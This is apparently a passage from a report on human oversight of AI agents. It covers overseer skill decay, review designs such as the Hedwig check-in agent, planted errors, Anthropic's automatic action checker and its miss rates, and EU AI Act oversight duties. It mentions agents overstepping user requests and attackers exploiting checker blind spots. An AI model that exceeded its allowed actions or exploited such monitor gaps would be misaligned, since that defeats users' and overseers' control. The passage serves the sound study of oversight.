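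Regulators may not know how much manual practice people get. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because constant use of automation does not reinforce that skill. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation audited the agency in 2016 and reported that it lacked a system for making sure that pilots who learn to manage automation keep up their hand-flying. The audit also found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, which would make it hard to tell whether the 2013 advice had worked.

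Supervisors can practice on a simulator instead of the real system. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. A simulator can also present failures that a supervisor might not otherwise see for twenty years. But if it keeps presenting the same few failures, people may learn to handle only those, as may have happened in the refresher courses taken by the pilots Casner studied.

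None of this shows how well task-sharing systems preserve skill. None of the 35 studies in Johnson's analysis measured skill over the long term, and only two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. Rules about recent practice also help only people who once had the skill. The grower's young assistant has nothing to refresh, and would need a season of running one bay by hand with the grower beside him. That would cost more than an annual exercise, and some tomatoes would be lost.

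### Remedies for people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues collect more than twenty remedies for people who use and oversee AI agents, and recommend combining several because one alone is unlikely to be enough. Most of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation or on simpler AI systems.

Having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's is among the better-tested ways to keep them engaged, and is meant to stop them from anchoring on its answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to change the ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with suggestions from an AI. Some had to decide first, some had to ask for the suggestion and some had to wait for it. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed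 some. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped most, which gives companies a reason not to offer them.

The experiment involved single pieces of advice. Nobody could predict each of the hundred commands an agent might run, and trying would take longer than the job. Committing to an answer first makes more sense for whole tasks. Before the grower opens the agent's list of late orders, she could write down how many she expects. If she writes twelve and the agent reports forty, she has a reason to check the list.

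Reviewing work in batches is meant to interrupt users less often and make better use of their attention. The agent finishes a sensible unit of work, then shows all the changes together so the user can see how they fit, which is hard to do from a string of separate requests. There is little direct evidence with agents. Wu and colleagues found that users who read diffs were also more likely to check sensitive actions, but that may only be because careful users do both. Batch review also comes too late for anything the agent can't undo, so it suits edits to a copy of a spreadsheet much better than emails to forty restaurants.

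*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a programming agent that checks in more or less often depending on the user and the action. Of the 21 experienced developers surveyed for the paper, 11 wanted check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81 per cent preferred intermediate checkpoints over a single confirmation at the end. However, people may prefer an arrangement in which they catch fewer errors.

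Hedwig scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, its security risk and how often the developer has approved similar ones. Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead silently, goes ahead and adds a line to a summary, or pauses for the developer's decision. Each decision the developer makes adjusts the scoring. She can also set limits that the scoring can't override, such as never touching a certain folder.

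Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. Claude Code received the same preferences in the form of written rules. Another AI model judged which of the 11 changes needed a check-in.

| Agent | Simulated developer | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 |
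| Claude Code with written rules | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None needed |
| Claude Code with written rules | Permissive | 0 | None needed |

Hedwig showed the cautious developer everything that developer wanted to see, but it interrupted the permissive one four times unnecessarily. No real developers took part in the comparison, so it tests whether the software follows a preference, not whether people pay more attention when the software asks.

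A deeper problem is that Hedwig learns partly from approvals, which people may give out of habit. In the evaluation, it treated an approval rate of 90 per cent or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests, whether or not they read them. If an agent treats habitual approval as trust, it will ask a tired user for approval less and less often. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could counteract this if the measure is good.

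Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. A supervisor who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Anthropic's permission study used a planted command to test people, but did not examine whether planting them regularly makes people better at catching errors. Becker's results suggest that planted errors would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody can list the ways an agent might fail.

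Other proposals involve monitoring the overseer continuously. An employer could check whether she spends less time on each review while approving just as much, or whether she stops asking for more information as the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues present the second measure as new, along with a check on whether an agent's writing gets smoother as its user gets tired. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a developer whose manager times her reviews can leave the review window open while she does something else.

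They also propose regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and separating the person who approves an agent's work from the person who benefits when it is finished. Separating these roles addresses motivation, which most of the other proposals do not. But it requires a second person, and companies often buy agents to avoid that expense.

### Taking people out of routine checks

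If people catch so little, it may be better to stop asking them to approve actions. Anthropic reached this conclusion and made an automatic checker the default in Claude Code. The checker, an AI model, examines the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, the agent normally looks for another way to proceed, and the user is notified if blocks accumulate.

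*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The testers in the permission study missed 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the testers and the checker judged different actions. With only 52 cases, the checker's true miss rate could also be from about 9 to 30 per cent, though even 30 per cent is far below the testers' rate.

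The checker can also make a human reviewer more useful, because she no longer has to look for something that almost never appears. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the checker blocks 83 of them along with about 400 harmless ones. If she reviews only the blocked actions, she sees about 483 instead of 100,000, and about one in six is harmful instead of one in 1,000.

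The other 17 harmful actions go ahead unseen. If she sampled actions at random, she would have to check about 5,900 to find one of them, which would take 16 hours at ten seconds each. She could measure the checker's miss rate much faster by giving it a hundred actions already known to be harmful. But that test wouldn't cover the kinds of harm nobody thought to include, which are the ones a person would be there to catch.

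A blind spot in the checker also affects every user at once, whereas one careless tester approves one bad command. An attacker who finds the blind spot can use it repeatedly. The checker can also stop working without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan point out that software can still compile when an automatic scanner has failed to analyse it, so production can continue without the check.

Removing people from routine checks also takes away their practice. In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker gives an organisation less reason to pay for skills it will need when the checker fails. A reviewer who sees only blocked actions may lose her sense of what normal work looks like. The case for automatic approval is strong for routine requests, where people were adding little. It is weaker as a complete plan, because somebody still has to decide what the agent may do, handle the cases the checker can't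 settle and notice when the checker is wrong.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as many used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

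Knowing about automation bias gives little protection by itself. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented it, even in experts. They also point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check that they could manage when an automated component was unavailable. The Act has no equivalent of the reactor operator's shifts or annual test, so a recruiter could meet the requirement on the day she is appointed and then go five years without assessing an application unaided.

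An EU amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An employer that hasn't yet introduced such a system could use the delay to test how well its staff do the work without AI, because it won't be able to find that out after they have relied on the system for a year.
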